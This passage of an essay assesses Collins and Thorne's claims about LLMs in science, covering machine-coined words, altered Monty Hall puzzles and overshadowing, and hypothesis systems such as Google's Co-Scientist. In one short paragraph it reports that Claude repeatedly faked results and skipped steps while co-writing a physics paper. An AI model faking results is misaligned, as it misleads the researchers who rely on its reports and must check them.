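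Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than predicted. The increase was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date and found no such rise, which makes it unlikely that ChatGPT was just reflecting an existing trend.

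An experiment with 496 people shows how this could happen. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 percent of the time and the alternative 17 percent. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and still used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

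Scientists are affected too. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues compared more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. They found that words LLMs tend to use, such as "significant", had become more common in both abstracts and talks. Collins and Thorne say that LLMs miss scientists' spoken discourse, but these studies suggest that LLMs already influence it, even when no LLM is in use, because scientists repeat words they have picked up from LLMs.

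This influence has little to do with invention. "Mug" is no better than "cup" for describing a picture, and no researcher needed "delve". People gained nothing by copying these words, so the spread of a word is poor evidence that it is useful.

The later history of "delve" supports Collins's argument better. Its use in science and technology podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell to about 15 percent below the prediction. OpenAI's newer models use the word less, which probably explains part of the fall. Yakura and his colleagues suggest that speakers also began to avoid it once people recognised it as a sign of AI writing. If so, whether a community keeps a word depends partly on where it thinks the word came from. Faraday, by contrast, silenced objections to his new terms by citing Whewell's authority.

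### Has any science adopted a machine's term?

| | New word | Useful distinction | Adopted by others | Needed by scientists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Supplied by people | By copies of the same model | No |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Yes, through training | Supplied by people | "Lack" also worked on a second model | No |
| Schut and colleagues | No | Yes, from AlphaZero | In part, by four grandmasters | No |
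| Ashery and colleagues | No, chosen from a list | No | By other agents | No |
| Sendra-Arranz and colleagues | Yes | Only between given pictures | By other agents | No |
| Yakura and colleagues | No | No | By podcasters | No |
| Geng and colleagues | No | No | By scientists | No |

The last column is empty, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no documented case of scientists relying on a term that an LLM coined. Such a case would be easy to miss, because a researcher who asks a chatbot to name an effect has no particular reason to credit it in the paper. It is also early. Planck's "energy element" took about a decade to become the "quantum", and LLMs have been doing research that specialists care about for much less time. The terms in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper are candidates, since mathematicians are already reworking the proof, but the terms would first have to appear in work on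 other problems.

### A word and the practice behind it

Most of these experiments would probably not trouble Collins. He writes in his essay that LLMs succeed by working within the "linguistic carapace" of groups that share a language, meaning that the models have the outer shell of the language without the life that produced it. He could say the same of an invented name for a picture of an alien rock. The agents never dig the rock up, compare it with others or argue about how it formed. They only try to match each other's answers, so their word is a label and not yet part of a language.

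This is a fair description of the naming games, but it less clearly applies to agents with a task of their own. When OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, what one group wrote could affect what another group tried next. If some agents made up a term for a recurring difficulty, and others used it to decide which approaches to drop, the term would have been part of a practice. OpenAI could search the agents' messages for such terms. Collins might answer that mathematics is a closed space, but that objection would be about the subject rather than the agents' use of words.

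In an experimental science the practice has to include apparatus, so the agents would have to work with people. Collins cannot require whoever coins a term to do the experiments, because Whewell coined terms and did none. An agent in a research group could likewise coin words, and the scientists' work would give those words something to refer to. The agent might even have an advantage over Whewell, because it could read all of the group's messages and notice that members use five different phrases for the same detector fault.

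Such an agent would also have to keep up with the words the group invents without its help. Kim and colleagues found that this is hard from training alone. Five models they followed over time could define only 13 to 30 percent of the words that appeared in the year their training data ended. This fits Collins and Thorne's argument that a learner which depends on published text is always somewhat behind. But when commercial models were given one sentence containing a word from after their training, they could define it 31 percent of the time, up from 11 percent without the sentence. An agent in a research group would see each new term many times and could ask what it meant.

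It is harder to know which distinctions deserve a word. An agent might name a hundred patterns in a detector's noise when only two matter. Collins would say that picking out those two takes the group's tacit knowledge, and he may well be right. But the scientists in the group have that knowledge and could choose, as they do with terms their human colleagues suggest. The agent would then contribute to the group's language without having mastered its judgement. Kim and colleagues leave open whether agents can belong to a community "as members rather than tools", and such an agent would be somewhere in between.

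Counting how often the scientists used the agent's words would not be enough. Participants in the podcast researchers' experiment picked up "mug" for no reason. Ashery and colleagues found that a large enough minority of agents that always used the same alternative could make a whole population abandon an established name. An agent that repeated its own term in every message might get it adopted in a similar way.

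A better experiment would test whether scientists keep using a machine's words because they need them or only because they have heard them often. In several research groups, an agent would introduce some terms for distinctions it had found in the group's data and others for arbitrary distinctions, and use both equally often for a few months. The experimenters would then remove the agent and see which terms the scientists kept using, and whether they used them to make decisions, such as which stretches of data to throw out. If only the terms for distinctions found in the data survived, the agent would have shown the fourth ability. If both sets disappeared, the agent might have had nothing useful to say, or the scientists might have dropped its words because they came from a machine, as speakers seem to have done with "delve". Having a colleague introduce the same terms in other groups would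 help distinguish these explanations.

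## The Monty Hall puzzle after the apocalypse

A scientist has to notice when a familiar answer no longer fits the question. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave LLMs a small test of this ability by moving the Monty Hall puzzle to a new setting, and they asked people the same question. They use the results to argue that LLMs seem to get cleverer only because people get cleverer and write down what they have worked out.

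### The original puzzle

Monty Hall hosted the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*. In the puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and a goat is behind each of the others. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door, say C, and shows a goat. He then offers the contestant the chance to switch to B.

The puzzle first appeared in a letter to *The American Statistician* in 1975, and Marilyn vos Savant made it famous in her *Parade* magazine column in 1990. She correctly advised switching. About 10,000 readers wrote to tell her she was wrong, according to *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem* (2018). *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* (2024) recounts that even the mathematician Paul Erdős doubted the answer until someone demonstrated it to him.

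The car is behind A with probability 1/3. If it is there, the host can open B or C, and opens C half the time. If it is behind B, he has to open C. So

P(car behind A | host opens C) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

That leaves 2/3 for B, so switching doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. This depends on the host knowing where the car is. If he opened a door at random and happened to reveal a goat, A and B would be equally likely. The case for switching also assumes that the contestant wants the car, which textbook versions usually make clear. The 2018 paper, for example, describes the goats as having "no value to you".

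### Glass doors

In 2023 Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall puzzle with glass doors. The contestant can see the car and should choose it, but ChatGPT still advised switching. Fraser said in *how to outwit generative ai* that he had expected this because the internet is full of explanations of why one should switch. When Fraser objected that the doors were transparent, ChatGPT replied that this was a common misconception.

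Newer models rarely make this mistake. Collins and Thorne think that the models learned from online discussion of Fraser's version during training, or that developers put in a correction "by hand". On this view, the glass doors became easy for LLMs once somebody had written down the explanation, just as the laser's short lead had become easy for strangers. Fraser is "quite sure" that OpenAI trains its models on such examples, and he suspects that the company corrects the errors one at a time as they appear. These are reasonable guesses, but neither he nor Collins and Thorne had access to the training data.

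Mind Matters (2023) predicted that developers would fix ChatGPT's answers to known puzzles but that it would keep failing new ones. In an exchange published by Mind Matters (2025), ChatGPT correctly extended the puzzle to four, five and ten doors but failed with two. If the host opens the only other door and shows a goat, the car must be behind the contestant's own door. ChatGPT applied its usual calculation and gave a nonsensical answer.

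Collins's follow-up fits the explanation less well. He made the doors opaque again, but had the goats leave droppings as they walked to their boxes. ChatGPT got this right too, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Probably nobody had discussed the goats' droppings online. ChatGPT may have learned from the glass doors that a clue can give away the car's position, but that is more general than the answer to one question.

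### What a survivor would want

For their own experiment, Collins and Thorne wanted a version of the puzzle that nobody had written about. In their prompt, a few survivors of an apocalypse agree to play Monty Hall's game. One box holds a car and the others hold goats. A contestant chooses box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant may then switch.

A survivor might well prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. The best choice then changes.

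| Choice | Chance of the car | Chance of a goat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay with A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Switch to B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Take the open box, C | 0 | 1 |

The original game does not allow the last choice, but nothing in the prompt forbids it.

All 20 LLM entries advised switching to B to win the car. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might change what the contestant wanted. Claude referred to "limited resources" and then said the mathematics was the same.

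All ten human answers that Collins and Thorne kept raised the possibility that a goat was now worth more. Six people advised staying with A, one wanted to take the goat in C, and three said it depended on what the contestant wanted. Two people wrongly thought that A and B were equally likely to contain a goat, although Collins and Thorne had just explained the original solution to them. The LLMs got the odds of winning the car right.

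### How fair was the comparison?

Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and excluded four. Two of these gave no reasons, and the other two disputed the solution to the original puzzle. Excluding them makes the human replies look more unanimous than they were, but it does not explain the difference between people and LLMs. Even if none of the four considered the goat's value, ten of the 14 people did, compared with none of the 20 LLM entries.

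The 20 entries also came from only ten companies, so they were not independent of one another. Six were OpenAI models, four were Google's, and xAI and DeepSeek supplied two each. It is safer to read the result as ten companies' products all missing the point than as 20 separate failures.

The difference in briefing is a more serious problem. The people heard the original puzzle and its solution, and then got nearly the same question with an apocalypse added. Anyone in that position would wonder what the apocalypse was for. The LLMs had learned the original in training, but their prompt contained only the second question, which gave less indication that the difference mattered to the questioner. Collins and Thorne could have given the LLMs the same briefing.

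The question is also ambiguous. The survivors have agreed to play "the Monty Hall game", whose aim is to win the car, so an LLM that took this literally correctly answered a reasonable reading of the question. The best answer would have covered both readings, as several of the people did, but the LLMs' omission is less serious than telling a contestant to switch away from a car that is visible through the glass. Collins and Thorne also tried only one wording, and Fraser points out that a model may answer the same question differently each time.

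Other versions of the puzzle avoid the ambiguity. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a public collection of altered puzzles, includes one with two luxury cars and a donkey. The host reveals a car, and the contestant wants to win the other one. The odds are the same as when the contestant wants a goat, so the contestant should stay, but most of the LLMs of the time recommended switching, which makes winning the donkey more likely. The collection was online by November 2024, so the mathematics of Collins and Thorne's version was not new in April 2025. Their version added the step of inferring a goat's value from an apocalypse.

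*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gives a harder version, with two sheep and a car. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, and the contestant wants that one. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, picks at random from the unchosen doors that hide a sheep. He opens the door and reveals the ordinary sheep.

In six such games, the contestant's door hides the car twice, the valuable sheep twice and the ordinary sheep twice, on average. The host shows the ordinary sheep in one of the two games where the contestant's door hides the car, in both where it hides the valuable sheep and in neither where it hides the ordinary sheep. The contestant's door therefore hides the valuable sheep in two of the three games where the host shows the ordinary sheep, so staying wins with probability 2/3. Nobody has to guess what the contestant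 wants, but anyone who repeats the usual advice to switch will get the puzzle wrong.

### Overshadowing

Researchers use the term "overshadowing" for errors a model makes when common knowledge overrides a less common detail. Collins and Thorne illustrate it with Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a box has an even chance of being poisoned. The writer Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that the cat was already dead when it went into the box, and asked for the probability that it would be alive a day later. The model answered 50 percent. Anand also asked how a farmer could cross a river with a goat in a boat that had room for both. GPT-4o gave a plan with several crossings, adapted from the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

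cpldcpu compares these mistakes to the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a person recognises a familiar pattern and follows a practised routine that does not suit the problem.

To measure how this happens in LLMs, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial text, which made it possible to control how often each fact appeared. The rate of errors R rose with the logarithm of P, the popularity of the dominant fact relative to the weaker one:

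R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), detects the problem by removing part of the prompt. If GPT-4o were about as likely to answer "50 percent" without the word "dead" as with it, the word would be having almost no effect.

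Collins and Thorne say that overshadowing could also describe their apocalypse result. LLMs would then fail because people have written so much about the old question, whereas their first explanation was that nobody has written about the new one. One way to test between these explanations is to ask a question with the same logic in a setting that does not resemble the famous puzzle. A model that fails for lack of a written discussion should fail this question too, while one that fails only because of overshadowing should do better.

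Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, with well-known puzzles that they had made trivially easy. One starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? For that to happen, the counts of the other two colours must both reach zero. Each meeting changes the difference between any two counts by 0 or 3, so those two counts must start with a difference divisible by 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons, and the answer is obviously yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one. The third version replaces the chameleons with football fans who change teams.

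These are the percentages of correct answers on 64 such puzzles for six of the nine models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better when the setting was new. This favours the overshadowing explanation, since nobody had written about the football fans either. It also counts against Collins and Thorne's claim that LLMs fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that people have not discussed in writing. They could fairly answer that changing chameleons into football fans does not make a new kind of question, but they would then need to explain why adding an apocalypse to the Monty Hall puzzle does.

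### Absorbed discussion or better reasoning?

Collins and Thorne argue that a model's success on one altered puzzle "has no consequences for the next truly novel problem". If they are right, newer models should improve only on versions of the puzzle that people have discussed. If the models have become better at reasoning, they should also improve on versions that nobody has published.

Malek and colleagues wrote the full set of 97 easy puzzles themselves by altering harder ones, and gave the same set to every model. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 17.5 percent and GPT-4o 19.6 percent. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better, with 59.8 percent for o1 and 74.2 percent for o3. Online discussion of the altered versions can't explain this gap. cpldcpu had also found that o1's reasoning helped because the model could correct earlier mistakes. But o3 still solved more of the difficult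 originals (87.6 percent) than of the easy versions, so reasoning had not removed the problem.

Reasoning can even make things worse. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits starts with a pair that is permanently infertile. An ordinary model correctly concluded that there would be no more rabbits. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and went back to the Fibonacci numbers. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues tested eleven LLMs on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions, inspired partly by Fraser. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the altered ones. Prompting the models to think in a structured way reliably helped but did not close the gap.

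Collins and Thorne's panel included three reasoning models, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. This may be because the apocalypse question contains no contradiction. A model that works through the dead-cat question has several chances to notice that a dead cat cannot be alive. But assuming that a survivor wants the car causes no error in the calculation, so rechecking it will not bring up the goat.

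Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *The Riddle Riddle*, using 30 riddles from the internet with a few words changed in each to remove the trick. One original asks how an egg can still be in a basket of six after six people have each taken one. The answer is that the last person took the basket too. In the altered version, only five people take an egg. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

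| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

The average result supports Collins and Thorne. In 90.8 percent of their mistakes on the altered riddles, the models were looking for a trick. Models that were better at reciting an original riddle tended to do worse on the altered version.

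Collins and Thorne have a harder time explaining the differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each complete 43 percent of the original riddles almost word for word when given the first 40 percent of the text. Yet Gemini beat the human average on the altered riddles, while Claude got fewer than a third right. Gemini had evidently memorized many of the originals and could still detect the changes. Google may have trained it on other altered riddles, which Collins and Thorne could call a correction by hand. Even so, it had learned to read riddles carefully, including ones that Fascendini and colleagues had only just altered.

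The models answered with extended reasoning turned off and had to explain their answers in one sentence, while the people could take as long as they liked. The results therefore show how recent models do when they answer quickly, and probably understate what they can do when they reason at length.

The two explanations are also compatible. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) reports that two LLMs trained further on logic puzzles memorised many of them but also got better at reasoning, and that their reasoning improved more as they memorised more. A model can absorb what people have written and learn from it how to solve problems they have not written about.

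As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the apocalypse experiment. Using the same prompt again would no longer tell us much, because Collins and Thorne predicted that LLMs would handle it differently within a year or two of their paper being published and discussed. A model that now mentioned the goat might have learned to do so from that discussion or worked it out by reasoning. A useful repeat would need unpublished settings, including some where the contestant's circumstances make the goat more valuable and others where the change is irrelevant, to catch a model that has merely learned to mention goats.

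### Do LLMs improve only because people do?

Collins and Thorne make a weaker and a stronger version of this claim. They first say that a class of apparent improvements in LLMs depends mainly on what people have written, and that they do not deny improvements from a model's design, size or training. A few paragraphs later, they say their "central argument" is that LLMs seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer".

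The limited claim is plausible for the glass doors, but the stronger one is wrong. Models have improved on altered puzzles that nobody had discussed, and OpenAI's agents proved a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations that no person had been able to prove. Collins can reply that mathematics is a closed space, where a model's answers can be checked, but he would then be accepting that training against a checker can make a model better at something people have not yet worked out. No such checker exists for what a survivor would want, so progress in mathematics does not guarantee that a model will think of the goat.

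## Hypotheses proposed by AI and judged by scientists

No program can check a new idea in biology the way Lean checks a proof, and testing one in a laboratory may take years. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, avoided this delay by testing an AI on a question his team had already answered. They had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria but had not yet published the answer. They put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on LLMs, and compared its suggestions with what they already knew. The test bears directly on Collins's argument because he thinks LLMs miss a great deal by not hearing what scientists tell one another before publication.

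### A shell that borrows its tail

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Its shell holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to particular bacteria and injects the DNA into them. Some pieces of bacterial DNA use phages to travel between bacteria. Many of these pieces carry genes for toxins or drug resistance. Biologists have traditionally called these pieces of DNA "parasites of parasites", according to the review *Mobile Genetic Elements as Key Drivers of Bacterial Evolution and Adaptation*.

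Most of these elements travel in shells built from phage proteins. Penadés's team described an exception in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature* (2023). Members of this family make their own shells and need only a tail from the phage. Biologists call a phage's shell a capsid, so the team named them capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs.

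The team had also found identical cf-PICIs in different species and even different genera. This was puzzling because each kind of phage infects only a narrow range of bacteria, so an element that took its tail from a phage in the same cell should have stayed among close relatives. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* that the shells can join with tails from phages of unrelated species, including tails floating outside the cell, and that a different tail lets the element enter different bacteria.

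Google's system worked on the question for two days. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether the company had access to his computer.

### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks ideas

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, explain how the system works. It ran on Gemini 2.0, a Google LLM, and divided the work among agents with different instructions:

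1. A scientist describes the goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, data or papers.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by writing out debates between imaginary experts.
3. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It breaks the hypothesis into assumptions, examines them one at a time and searches for earlier publications of the same idea.
4. A ranking agent holds a tournament in which pairs of hypotheses compete. For the leading ones it writes a debate of several turns before picking a winner.
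5. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the best hypotheses. The new versions have to compete in the tournament too, and never replace the old ones.
6. A meta-review agent summarises the faults that keep coming up, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points by winning and loses them by losing. In the standard version, a hypothesis rated d points above its opponent should win with probability

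1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 200 points means 76 percent.

Average ratings rose as the system ran longer. But an LLM decides which hypothesis wins, so a rising rating shows only that the later hypotheses are better at persuading an LLM. Gottweis and his colleagues also asked experts to rank the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Four equally good systems would each average 2.5, so the experts' preference for Co-Scientist was slight.

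The reflection agent needed its literature search to judge novelty. It scored the novelty of already published ideas at 6.14 out of 10 without the search and 2.38 with it. Collins and Thorne would expect this. The agent judges novelty by what is in print, so it would presumably give a high score to an unpublished idea that every specialist had heard at a conference and dismissed.

### Had the team already published the answer?

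A 2025 New Scientist article, *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, raised the main objection to the cf-PICI result, which was that the system had received the team's 2023 paper. The team had already stated in that paper's title that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from phages outside the cell.

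Penadés accepts much of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told the magazine, and the system put the bits together. He added that none of the other AI systems his team tried had found the answer, even though the team had given some of them the paper that described it. In remarks quoted in the forum post *sparks of original thought*, he says that the system's four other hypotheses all made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, likewise report that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. A hypothesis that was new to the specialists is better evidence of originality than one that matched their own, but an experiment is still needed to show whether it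 is true.

The last step may have been harder for the team than for the machine, because in 2023 the biologists believed that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. The New Scientist article suggests that the system missed this apparent restriction. If so, it did well because it did not share the specialists' assumption. Collins treats a group's shared understanding as something an outsider lacks, but a newcomer who absorbs that understanding also absorbs its mistakes. Most of what specialists take for granted is true, however, and a system that ignored all of it would mostly produce nonsense.

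Comparing the system's two days with the team's years of work is misleading. Penadés and his colleagues had studied these elements for about a decade, and they spent much of that time discovering facts that the system received at the start. They had also noticed that identical elements in distant species needed an explanation. When they asked the system for one, they already knew the question had a good answer, which a scientist choosing what to work on does not know.

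It is also hard to know how much weight to give a single success, because nobody has published how often Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was wrong. By February 2025 scientists had entered at least 203 research goals into the system, and Gottweis and his colleagues describe laboratory results in three areas.

Still, the result counts against a simple version of Collins's argument, in which an LLM cannot know what a small group knows until the group writes it down. Here the group had written down enough for a reader to work out the rest. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) suggests that a new conceptual idea that somebody can explain in words would be better proof of understanding than a difficult computation. The borrowed tail is such an idea, although the machine was not the first to have it.

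### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Gottweis and his colleagues also tested suggestions whose outcome nobody knew. They gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, and asked it which drugs might work against a cancer they were not meant for. Cancer specialists looked at 30 of its top suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five to test in the laboratory. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish.

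Doctors had already tried binimetinib, with limited success, in a trial on heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had a particular mutation. Co-Scientist therefore proposed giving it to patients who had not yet had any treatment. In a later analysis of practical use, it recommended the drug for frail, heavily treated patients, because binimetinib does not interact badly with common antifungal medicines. This second group sounds much like the patients in the earlier trial, though the two recommendations are not strictly contradictory.

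The researchers then asked the system for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in a laboratory. Experts picked three from its list, and one, KIRA6, worked on some cells. The table gives the concentration that halved the survival of each type of cell, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
| --- | --- |
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
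| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

KIRA6 was 18 times more potent against KG-1a cells than against the comparison cells, which is promising. But it was less potent against two of the four types of leukaemia cell than against the comparison cells. Other researchers had explored the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this disease, and Co-Scientist rated the idea as only moderately novel.

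The experiments didn't compare the system's choices with drugs chosen at random or by specialists working alone, so they don't show how much the system improved the odds of success. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends concluding only that the system, guided by experts, generated candidates that were supported by tests in laboratory dishes. Gottweis and his colleagues agree that this is far from showing that the drugs would help patients.

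A smaller test on liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, did include a human competitor. Gary Peltz of Stanford University tried three drugs based on the AI's suggestions and two of his own choice on miniature livers grown from human cells. Two of the AI's drugs showed promise and neither of his did, although he had more published evidence for his. With so few drugs, this could easily be luck. If two of five drugs work, a random split into groups of three and two puts both in the group of three 30 percent of the time. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist "There is nothing new here", saying that all the AI's drugs were already known to act against fibrosis.

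*The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) describes how Matthew Schwartz of Harvard wrote a theoretical physics paper with Claude Opus 4.5, guiding it as he would a second-year graduate student. Claude repeatedly faked results and skipped steps. Schwartz spent more than 50 hours supervising it, exchanged more than 51,000 messages and went through 110 drafts. He checked its work against his own calculations, which he did not show it. The paper took two weeks instead of three to five months. This was something like an apprenticeship, but a human student would have kept what she learned, and a conversation does not change an LLM's weights.

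| | Who chose the question | Who produced the data | Who judged the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cf-PICIs | Penadés's team | The same team, beforehand | The same team |
| Leukaemia | Google's researchers and clinicians | Laboratory scientists, on drugs that experts had picked | The researchers, by a standard test of cell survival |
| Liver fibrosis | Peltz and colleagues | Peltz and colleagues | The same group, though an outsider disputed the novelty |
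| Physics paper | Schwartz | Claude, under his supervision | Schwartz, using his own calculations |

People did nearly everything in the table that Collins considers hard, and they did not need to argue about what would count as a result. Gottweis and his colleagues describe the search for leukaemia drugs as a problem with a large but finite set of about 78,000 drug–disease pairs, and they deliberately used established laboratory methods. This description closely fits Collins's idea of a closed space, so he can accept these successes without changing his argument. The cf-PICI question was more open, since nobody supplied a list of possible mechanisms, but microbiologists agreed on how to test an answer.

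Other systems do more than propose hypotheses. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also suggests experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. *Quo Vadis?*, an article on AI and scientific discovery, argues that AI is already a significant participant in science, with people setting the objective and supervising. Collins could accept that, as long as setting the objective is not treated as a minor part of the work.

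### What thousands of scientists thought of the ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate ideas without testing them. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and invited their authors to judge LLMs' ideas about the subjects of their own papers. Of the 112,101 scientists who received an invitation, 6,749 (about 6 percent) took part, and they returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and previous work with AI, but may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe, such as curiosity about chatbots.

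An LLM first extracted each paper's central puzzle, some background and the authors' own hypothesis. In one example, lenders give small loans to groups of poor borrowers and hold every member responsible if one defaults. The puzzle is why these borrowers repay more reliably than similar people with individual loans, and the authors' hypothesis is that members watch and put pressure on one another. Twenty-six LLMs then proposed hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. Each author received five of these, selected to be as different from one another as possible, and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it.

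The 26 models were OpenAI's o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, DeepSeek R1, two "deep research" systems that search the web, and 19 models that answered without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some were very small, none came from Anthropic, and all are now old. Gemini 3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are already mentioned as newer models in the paper on Co-Scientist, and stronger ones have come out since, including GPT-6 Astra. The study is therefore better evidence of how scientists react to machines' ideas than of how good those ideas are today.

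Models that did not reason at length proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper, even when different companies had built them. Bao and his colleagues call this a "hivemind". Reasoning models proposed hypotheses that differed more from those of the other models, from people's and from each other's. The researchers could not firmly conclude whether reasoning models or people had more varied ideas, so the word "diverge" in the title overstates the problem for the better models.

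"Negate" refers to null hypotheses, under which something has no effect or two things are unrelated. Scientists do not often propose these, but every LLM in the study proposed them even less often. Even the systems that could search the web rarely proposed them.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some scientists may have known by then that they had found no effect. The models had to explain a puzzle, such as why group loans do better, and the hypothesis that they don't would not answer that question. The program that counted null hypotheses may also have missed some. Its 99.5 percent accuracy was measured on example sentences generated by an LLM, which are probably easier to classify than the sentences scientists write.

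Bao and his colleagues also ran this program on the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of papers with no null claim had been falling for years, then rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They blame LLMs for the rise, but they did not compare papers whose authors had used an LLM with papers whose authors had not, so something else may have contributed. The rise would also be surprisingly fast if LLMs were influencing which hypotheses scientists chose, because many papers published in 2023 reported research that began before ChatGPT existed. The speed would be easier to explain if LLMs were helping to write the abstracts and leaving out negative findings.

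### Do machines do worst where scientists disagree most?

Social scientists rated the LLMs' ideas as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in any other field did. Bao and his colleagues think this is because social scientists have competing interpretations and changing theories, so a model has no consensus to imitate. Collins would predict the same pattern, because he expects machines to do best in hypernormal sciences.

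Several other explanations fit the pattern. The study did not measure how much the scientists in each field disagree. The scientists also did not rate any ideas proposed by other people, so social scientists may be stricter about everyone's ideas. Social scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas. Medical researchers were about 8 percent more favourable, even after accounting for their ratings of the ideas' quality. Most of this gap came from senior social scientists. Among social scientists, willingness to adopt an idea fell by about half a point between the least cited and the most cited, while among biologists it fell by less than a tenth of a point. But seniority did not affect ratings of quality, so it does not explain why social scientists thought the ideas were worse.

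Comparing large fields is also a crude way to test a theory about small groups. Biology includes both routine gene sequencing and bitter disputes, and Collins's claim is about the disputes. The researchers sorted the papers into 117 subtopics, which would allow a closer comparison if somebody measured disagreement in each one. They left out arXiv, partly because LLMs were trained on so much of it, so the study provides little evidence about physics, where Collins did his fieldwork.

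### Machines as judges

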